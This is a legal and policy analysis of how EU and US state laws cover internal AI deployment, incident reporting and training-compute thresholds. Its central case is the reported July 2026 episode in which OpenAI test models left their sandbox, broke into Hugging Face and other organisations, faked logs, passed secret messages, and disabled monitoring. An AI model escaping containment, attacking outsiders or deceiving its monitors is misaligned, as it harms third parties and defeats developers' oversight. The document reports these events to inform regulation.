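An agent that only summarises meeting notes would probably qualify for the exception. The research agent is a harder case because, if it writes much of the training code for the company's next public model, a regulator could call its work essential to that product. The company could answer that human programmers would have written the same code, only more slowly. Neither Pistillo's main argument nor this exception has a secure legal basis, because recitals, the explanatory text at the start of an EU law, aren't binding by themselves, and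 the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts.

### The two research exemptions

Even if the general-purpose chapter covers internal models, the company might rely on one of two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. An AI company might well describe its research agent that way.

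Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly. Another recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research normally involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions. The closest equivalents in AI are small experimental models, such as one that researchers deliberately train with a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it. Research on using chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Kwon and Casper agree that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

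Neither part of the chemicals test applies neatly to AI. Size is an unreliable guide because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose is hard to determine because a general discovery about how models learn may be used in next year's product. Still, the agent in the example fails on the plain wording. Its model can do many kinds of work, so the company did not develop it specifically for science, and the agent's main job is to improve future products.

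Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, a company would be exempt while it trained and tested a model, but the exemption would end when its engineers began to use the model for their work.

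In practice, there may be no clear moment when testing stops and use begins. During the late training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave staff several versions for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and a growing number of employees used them. The first few users were arguably testers. By the time much of the company depended on the model, their use was hard to call testing, but the Act provides no criterion for deciding when testing became use.

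### Which reading is stronger

For a model that staff in the EU use every day through a system with tools, the case for coverage is stronger. Reading the Act to cover such a model gives effect to the words "for own use" and explains why Recital 97 exempts only some internal processes. That exception would be unnecessary if internal models were always outside the Act. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

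The case for applying the Act is weaker if the company keeps the agent away from its Dublin office, because putting a system into service for own use counts only if the use is in the EU. The Act can also apply where a foreign system's output is used in the EU, for example when engineers in San Francisco send the agent's research results to Dublin. But that rule mentions systems, not general-purpose models, so the duties on systemic risk may still not apply. A company that kept both the agent and its results in California could probably avoid the Act until it released something in the EU.

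A company that intends to release a model has a weaker case for arguing that the rules don't apply before release, because the EU code of practice requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. The legal status of models that never reach customers is the most uncertain.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, after Kwon and Casper wrote. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Losing market access would matter little for a model the company never intended to sell, so fines are the more relevant threat.

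By the end of August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 developers, Huxiu reports. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In November it asked both companies for more detail, including how they had changed their security and safety practices, Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

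These questions don't settle whether the Act covers the companies' unreleased models. Both companies also sell models in the EU, so the Commission has reasons to question them either way. Pistillo's reading will remain untested until the Commission imposes a duty that depends on it and a company challenges that decision in court.

### Internal use in California and New York

The California and New York statutes avoid much of this uncertainty by mentioning internal use. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers also send the state regular, confidential summaries of this risk. If they report a safety incident, they must state whether it involved internal use.

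The public learns much less, because companies have to publish transparency reports only when they release a model. A model that stays in-house might appear only in the confidential summaries.

The main uncertainty in both laws is when in-house use becomes "extensive" enough to require a safety review beforehand. Kwon and Casper point out that the undefined term could refer to how long or how heavily staff use the model, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how far it relies on the results. If ten engineers used an agent to run all of a company's training experiments, there would be few users, but the company would rely heavily on the agent. The ambiguity does limited damage because the duty to send regular summaries applies whether or not the use is "extensive".

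A more serious weakness is that neither state can independently check the summaries. Developers don't have to include the underlying test results or describe their methods in detail, so officials must largely take the company's word. Illinois has since gone further by requiring annual outside audits, but these don't begin until January 2028.

The duties on internal use also apply only to large developers, those above a revenue threshold, and a company that keeps its models in-house has no customers paying for them. An investor-funded laboratory could use a frontier model to automate its research for years and remain below the threshold. The exemption for smaller companies is deliberate, but it is poorly suited to a risk that doesn't depend on sales.

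### The federal proposal of 2025

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Some of the dangers it named, such as loss of control and "scheming", in which a model deceives the people overseeing it, are closely associated with internal use. Developers of advanced systems would have had to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request.

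In principle, this duty could cover a company that trained a very large model only for its own research. But the bill defined "deploy" as releasing a system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody, and its main sanction was a ban on deploying a system without complying. As Kwon and Casper read the bill, that ban would not affect a company that kept its system in-house. Such a company could ignore the programme for years, and officials would be unlikely to find out unless an employee told them.

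### Systems that change and regulators who can't see them

A bill that clearly covered internal use would still have to address the other two gaps. The table, based on Kwon and Casper's comparison, shows how those gaps appear in the four regimes.

| Regime | What leads to a new assessment or report | What the authority learns about internal models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A material change in the model, as judged by the developer | A general safety framework and serious incidents; more on request |
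| California SB 53 | Regular summaries, a yearly review of the framework, and the developer's own criteria for major changes | Confidential risk summaries and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus a register of large developers |
| Federal bill (2025) | Assessment before release; yearly updates of the programme's plan to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

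A company normally has a reason to keep a released product stable, since customers dislike software that changes every day, but an internal system has no such customers. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March, the system may be able to do much more than the version the company assessed. The company may also have copied it into several variants that have each developed differently.

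California and New York would receive a summary at the end of the quarter, after the changes had happened. The EU code is better designed for this problem because it links reassessment to events, such as a model gaining access to new tools or using more computation when it runs. But the developer decides whether a change is material. If it judges each small update separately, it may find none of them material, even though their combined effect is considerable.

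To determine whether a law covers an internal model, regulators need facts such as how much computation went into training it and what it can do, but they can often demand these facts only from a company they already know is covered. An internal model also lacks the outside users, researchers and journalists who might report a problem with a public one.

New York requires large developers to register with the state and renew their entry every two years. Officials can use the register to see which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have. California relies more on insiders. It requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and it protects those who report them. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's RAISE Act.

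For internal models, EU regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety process. The code's detailed reports on a model's capabilities and test results are due when a developer places the model on the market. If Pistillo is right that building a model into an internal system counts as market placement, those reports would arguably be due then too. The dispute over scope therefore also affects how much the Commission can learn about internal models.

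Even a detailed report can be wrong. In an open letter in November 2026, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results, Uuk reports. Some evidence suggests that outside checks find things companies miss. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. He needed Anthropic's cooperation to do this, and none of the four regimes guarantees routine access of this kind to a company's internal systems.

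### Research burdens and trade secrets

One objection to regulating internal use is that it would slow ordinary research. Engineers try many versions of a model and abandon most of them. If every version needed a formal assessment, companies would spend a lot of time documenting harmless experiments. Kwon and Casper accept that badly designed rules could discourage useful experiments.

A narrower definition would help. Charnock and colleagues limit their proposals to models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. This would exclude a model that helps the legal department search contracts, but include a publicly available model if the company also used it to train the next one. That makes sense because the danger comes from the work a model does and the access it has, whether or not customers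 have the same model. Kwon and Casper similarly suggest duties that depend on whether a system does important work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards.

The drawback is that only the company knows what tasks its models perform. A limit on the total computation a model uses in-house would be easier to verify and harder to evade. But heavy use isn't necessarily dangerous, and a model could do serious damage with very little computation.

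Even infrequent reports can be useful. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers already publish scores on the relevant tests when they release a model, so the extra work should be manageable, although some of these tests are difficult to run reliably.

A stronger objection is that reports could expose confidential information. A report on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy or an upcoming model to rivals. If it showed a large shift towards automated research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. A detailed description of safeguards could also help an attacker or a model evade them.

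Most of these problems arise from publishing information, and regulators don't need it to be published. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary, sometimes after a delay, and sending sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already show regulators information they keep from competitors. Anthropic has also shared internal documents with METR for a review of sabotage risks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers examine unreleased versions of their safeguards.

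Confidential reporting still has drawbacks. A regulator needs secure storage and staff who can understand the reports, and a leak could be very damaging. Charnock and colleagues also concede that a company may be embarrassed or investigated if officials dislike what they read. That is a weak reason to withhold the information, since the reports are largely meant to uncover dangerous practices. There is therefore a good case for confidential reporting on a short list of high-risk tasks, and SB 53 already provides a basic version of it. The law mainly lacks a way to test whether the reports are true.

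## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under existing law

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models left their test environment and, without being told to attack another company, entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

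The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. There were no reports of injuries, and the known financial damage was small. Laws that could apply include the state frontier laws, the EU AI Act, computer-crime law and general civil law.

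### Whether California required a report

Of the three state frontier AI laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. But New York's and Illinois's laws define a "critical safety incident" identically to California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. Any uncertainty in California's law will therefore carry over to the other two.

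Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident that falls into one of four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

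The break-in does not fit any of the first three categories. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the statute counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in therefore depends on whether it fits the deception category.

The exclusion in California's SB 53 covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so the text does not support the claim in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. An April test of Anthropic's Mythos model comes closer to the exclusion because it was meant to produce an escape. KQED reports that the researcher had asked the model to get out of a closed environment.

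The words "designed to elicit" would have no effect if a test met them just by inviting a model to get around whatever stands in its way, as a hacking test with the filters off arguably does. Almost any misconduct during almost any test would then be exempt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion. They are less sure about the other elements and conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

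One of those elements is deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the models might simply have used every means available to finish the task. In late August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. It found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is a good example of a deceptive technique against monitoring. A court might still ask whether a model can deceive without intending to, but the statute refers to "techniques" and doesn't mention intent.

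The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some extent, and that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute describes.

There is a reasonable argument, though, that the incident was reportable under SB 53's deception category. The conduct named in the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. The harm was far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe, but the deception category requires evidence of increased risk, not harm on that scale. The Legislature also directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one stated purpose of incident reports is to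 inform the government of emerging risks.

The statute gives no baseline for "increased". The break-in revealed a considerably greater risk than OpenAI and the state believed existed before July, but it may have revealed very little added risk compared with other models of similar ability.

State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office administers the reporting system, so its view deserves some weight. But he spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their evidence of faked logs, and no court has ruled on the point. The argument that OpenAI had to report is now stronger than it was in July, though it could still fail on the question of catastrophic risk.

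Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism holds whichever reading is right. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much danger an incident revealed, until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to prompt that investigation, yet under SB 53 the duty to report depends on its results. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an incident involves deception or loss of control, but also when it is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security.

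### What a report would have told the state

Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, officials would have received very little information, and the public would not have seen the report. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a report could leave out, among other things, how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

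Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's account and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. SB 53 does not give California the right to send in its own investigators.

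State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes the Hugging Face incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. This is plausible, because SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, whether or not the model deceived anyone. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of "critical harm", so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and the audits would have been more useful than the difference in definition.

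### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
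- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition also depends on harm but is easier to meet than California's. Property harm must be serious but has no billion-dollar minimum, and a theft of personal data could count as a breach of fundamental-rights rules. The code of practice goes further and calls for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days.

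Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

The Act's reporting duty applies to developers of models on the EU market. When OpenAI identified its two models on 21 July, only one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time of the break-in, OpenAI had a duty to report that model's part in any serious incident, whatever the status of the other model. But whether a test includes a released model has no bearing on how dangerous the test is. If an unreleased model broke into another company on its own, the duty to report would depend on the unsettled question of whether the Act covers internal models.

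A future incident could also fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused too little harm. If a model got out of its test environment and an engineer stopped it before it reached anyone else's computers, the incident would probably not meet the definition, even though the AI Office would have good reason to want to know about it.

OpenAI faced little risk of a fine in any case, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August and probably don't cover a late report from July.

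### Computer-crime law and intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A person who did what OpenAI's models did would probably have committed a crime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary. But the law does not treat a model as a person who can commit a crime. According to OpenAI, its staff intended the models to hack only inside the test, and no employee meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

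Under the American statute, someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it commits an offence, even if they didn't intend the damage. The break-in itself must be intentional, so this provision doesn't help a prosecutor who can prove only that a company was careless in containing its models.

The attack took place in the United States, but Mishcon de Reya asks how British law would treat a similar case. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers someone who is reckless about impairing a computer, but that person must also know that the act is unauthorised. A researcher who honestly believed that the models were confined to a test would lack the knowledge that both sections require.

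Neither statute makes it a crime to release or test a dangerous system recklessly. This is a gap in criminal law, and Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of a new offence for people whose negligence or recklessness lets such a system loose. The offence would have to be narrow, because security researchers routinely release tools that can cause harm, and defenders depend on many of them.

The gap may be somewhat smaller for the next company. As Mishcon de Reya says, other developers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen an attack of this kind. Foreseeing a risk still amounts to recklessness at most, but English courts can infer intent when a person knows that a result is virtually certain. A company that kept running a test after several such escapes would be closer to having that knowledge.

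### Two lawsuits in California

Civil law doesn't always require intent, and two plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in California over the break-in. The public-interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed its suit on 29 September under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. LASST claims, in part, that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law, which applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission.

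Like a prosecutor, LASST would find it hard to prove knowledge. It alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding facts one strongly suspects to be true. Evidence that OpenAI noticed strange activity in May and carried on testing would help LASST, but it might show only poor judgement.

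A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so OpenAI can't rely on that defense. LASST still has to prove every element of its claim, including knowledge, where the computer-access law requires it.

The group must also show that it has the right to sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and OpenAI's models did not attack LASST itself. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. It wants an injunction against unauthorised access and unfair business practices, not damages. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

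California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the more serious case on 16 November. He doesn't have to show a loss of his own. His complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks.

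In other incidents alleged in the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, public-information websites and foreign government databases with health information, and gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents, and refused to give details of the rest.

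Bonta's suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the doctrine of public nuisance. Under the Unfair Competition Law, misleading safety promises can be unlawful even if no statute requires the safeguards. A developer that told the public nothing about its testing would be harder to sue for deception. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that allows the state to stop conduct that endangers or disrupts a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer at risk. OpenAI can reply that the harm so far has been limited and that a possible future attack is too uncertain to count as a nuisance.

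California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants the company to give up profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

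If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer who saw a misleading statement. The order to change practices is probably the most important part of the case, because it could give California a power over internal testing that the Legislature never wrote into SB 53. SB 53 doesn't rule out such a suit, because it states that its duties don't limit remedies under other laws.

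OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points out that it published a technical report, commissioned the independent investigation, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and says it is cooperating with the Attorney General. That other companies have the same problem is a weak defence to a deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public, but it is more relevant to what counts as reasonable care. As of early December 2026, both cases are pending, with no reported ruling on the merits in either.

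### Whether alarm leads to the wrong remedies

Some people worry that the incident will lead to bad law. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI presented a failure of its own security as proof of how powerful its models are, and that politicians accepted this account. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down or limit their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

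Klonick, a law professor, thinks a kill switch is the wrong response to a company that turned off its safeguards and built a faulty test environment. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. She also warns that a poor choice could be hard to reverse, as with the website cookie notices that people still click through.

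Klonick is largely right about the remedies. A kill switch would have done little during the attack, since OpenAI says it didn't know its models were attacking Hugging Face. An outside audit might have found the weakness beforehand. But the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, as Klonick herself proposes, so it is closer to her proposals than she suggests. She also writes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to internal deployment at all. SB 53 does apply to it, though weakly, through its safety frameworks and confidential risk summaries.

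Later events have weakened Klonick's claim that alarm leads regulators astray. She noted on 29 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had called for regulation. Within a month, both had asked for the kind of rule she favours. Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

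Her account of the cause also needs some revision. She argued that the evidence showed ordinary companies cutting corners, and that good rules didn't depend on believing that models were about to go rogue. The investigators' findings about secret messages and faked logs came a month later. In October, Boone reports, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Corner-cutting probably explains why the attack was possible. But an auditor who relied on a company's logs could be misled by the system under audit, so standards for internal tests need to account for models that interfere with monitoring.

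### Similar incidents and the remaining gap

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's cases show the gap in SB 53 more clearly than the Hugging Face incident does. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet because of a configuration error. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The fourth category doesn't apply because there was no deception, and the others don't apply because there was no death, injury or catastrophic damage.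 A frontier model can therefore break openly into another company's systems without triggering any duty to report under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

It is unclear how California law applies to the Hugging Face incident. A court could find that the faked logs and the unsupervised attack met the fourth category, or the Legislature could resolve the question by amending the definition. EU law was probably clear enough to require a report if the harm was serious, though a similar incident involving only unreleased models would again raise the question of whether the law applies. Criminal law has a gap where a company is reckless but does not intend a break-in. California's general civil law may cover that conduct, and Bonta's case is the best available test of whether it does.

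OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would close part of the reporting gap. It would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably Anthropic's cases. It would not cover agents that took over only their developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents allegedly did. Yet a model that can do this may also be able to disable the monitoring meant to keep it out of other parties' systems.

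## Training-compute thresholds and what falls below them

The three state frontier laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model just below one of these thresholds may be as dangerous as one just above it, yet its developer has fewer duties.

Some of the world's best models fall below a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer operations than that to train. They included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

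### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the main case for this kind of rule. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to obtain the chips and plan the schedule. A regulator can therefore learn about a powerful model before anyone uses it, whereas test results come only once the model exists. Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. A company that rents out chips can tell roughly how much work its chips have done without seeing the customer's code or data.

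Compute also roughly tracks general capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how models make regularly fewer errors in predicting text as training compute increases. The link with practical abilities is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic, which early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do until the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² operations. So a compute figure suggests that a model is powerful, but not which dangerous things it can do.

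Finally, a high threshold spares small developers. Training a frontier model costs millions of dollars, which most universities and startups can't spend.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter, though they don't claim that it measures danger. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs.

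### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data and a separate one for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations per second. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model exceeded 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

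The table lists the main thresholds that governments and legislatures have adopted or nearly adopted.

| Instrument | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵, as a presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million; for fine-tuning a covered model, 3 × 10²⁵ and $10 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
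| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | 10²⁶ | In force from January 2027 |

The EU threshold is more flexible than the others. The Commission can change the number without a new act of Parliament, and it can classify a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that SB 53 has no such route. If a model below California's threshold turned out to be very dangerous, the Legislature would have to amend the statute to cover it.

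### How to estimate training compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

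Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts its pre-training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

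A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same data, takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below both thresholds. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 400 billion parameters that used 30 billion for each token would therefore also take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 190,000 chip-weeks, such as 19,000 chips for ten weeks. Real chips never run at full speed for that long, so the true number would be higher. A training run that needs this many chips is hard to hide from whoever supplies the chips or the electricity.

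Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). A difference of this size rarely matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

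*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes rely on compute figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to confirm them or to detect unreported training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. That could catch a false declaration, but it would also flag developers who had found a more efficient method.

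### What counts towards the total

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters change to make successful attempts more likely. They may also train it on synthetic data written by other AI models.

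Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. Later training has since taken a much larger share of compute for some models. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training, and Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in Grok 4. A law that counted only pre-training could therefore miss about half the compute used to train a model like Grok 4.

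Current laws also count compute used after pre-training. A recital to the EU AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model.

These general phrases don't settle every case. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that produces training material which depends on the model's current state. They test the rule on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the learning step would have left out more than 99 percent of the computation. Their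 rule counts the computation used to play these games, because the program's moves depended on what it had learned so far. For the same reason, it would count the computation a language model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to produce datasets that could also train other models. This avoids counting the same compute several times, but it fits poorly with the recital, which expressly mentions synthetic data. It could also create a significant loophole, since a developer could use a great deal of compute to have a powerful model write a dataset and then train a much smaller model on it.

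A law also needs a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to make its changes. SB 1047 instead set a fixed amount of compute, as the table shows. A fixed amount is easier to apply, because the company may not know how much compute the original developer used.

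### How capability grows without crossing the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to make a model more capable while keeping its training compute low. Developers use all four for ordinary commercial reasons, so the fact that a model falls below the threshold is not evidence that its developer was evading it.

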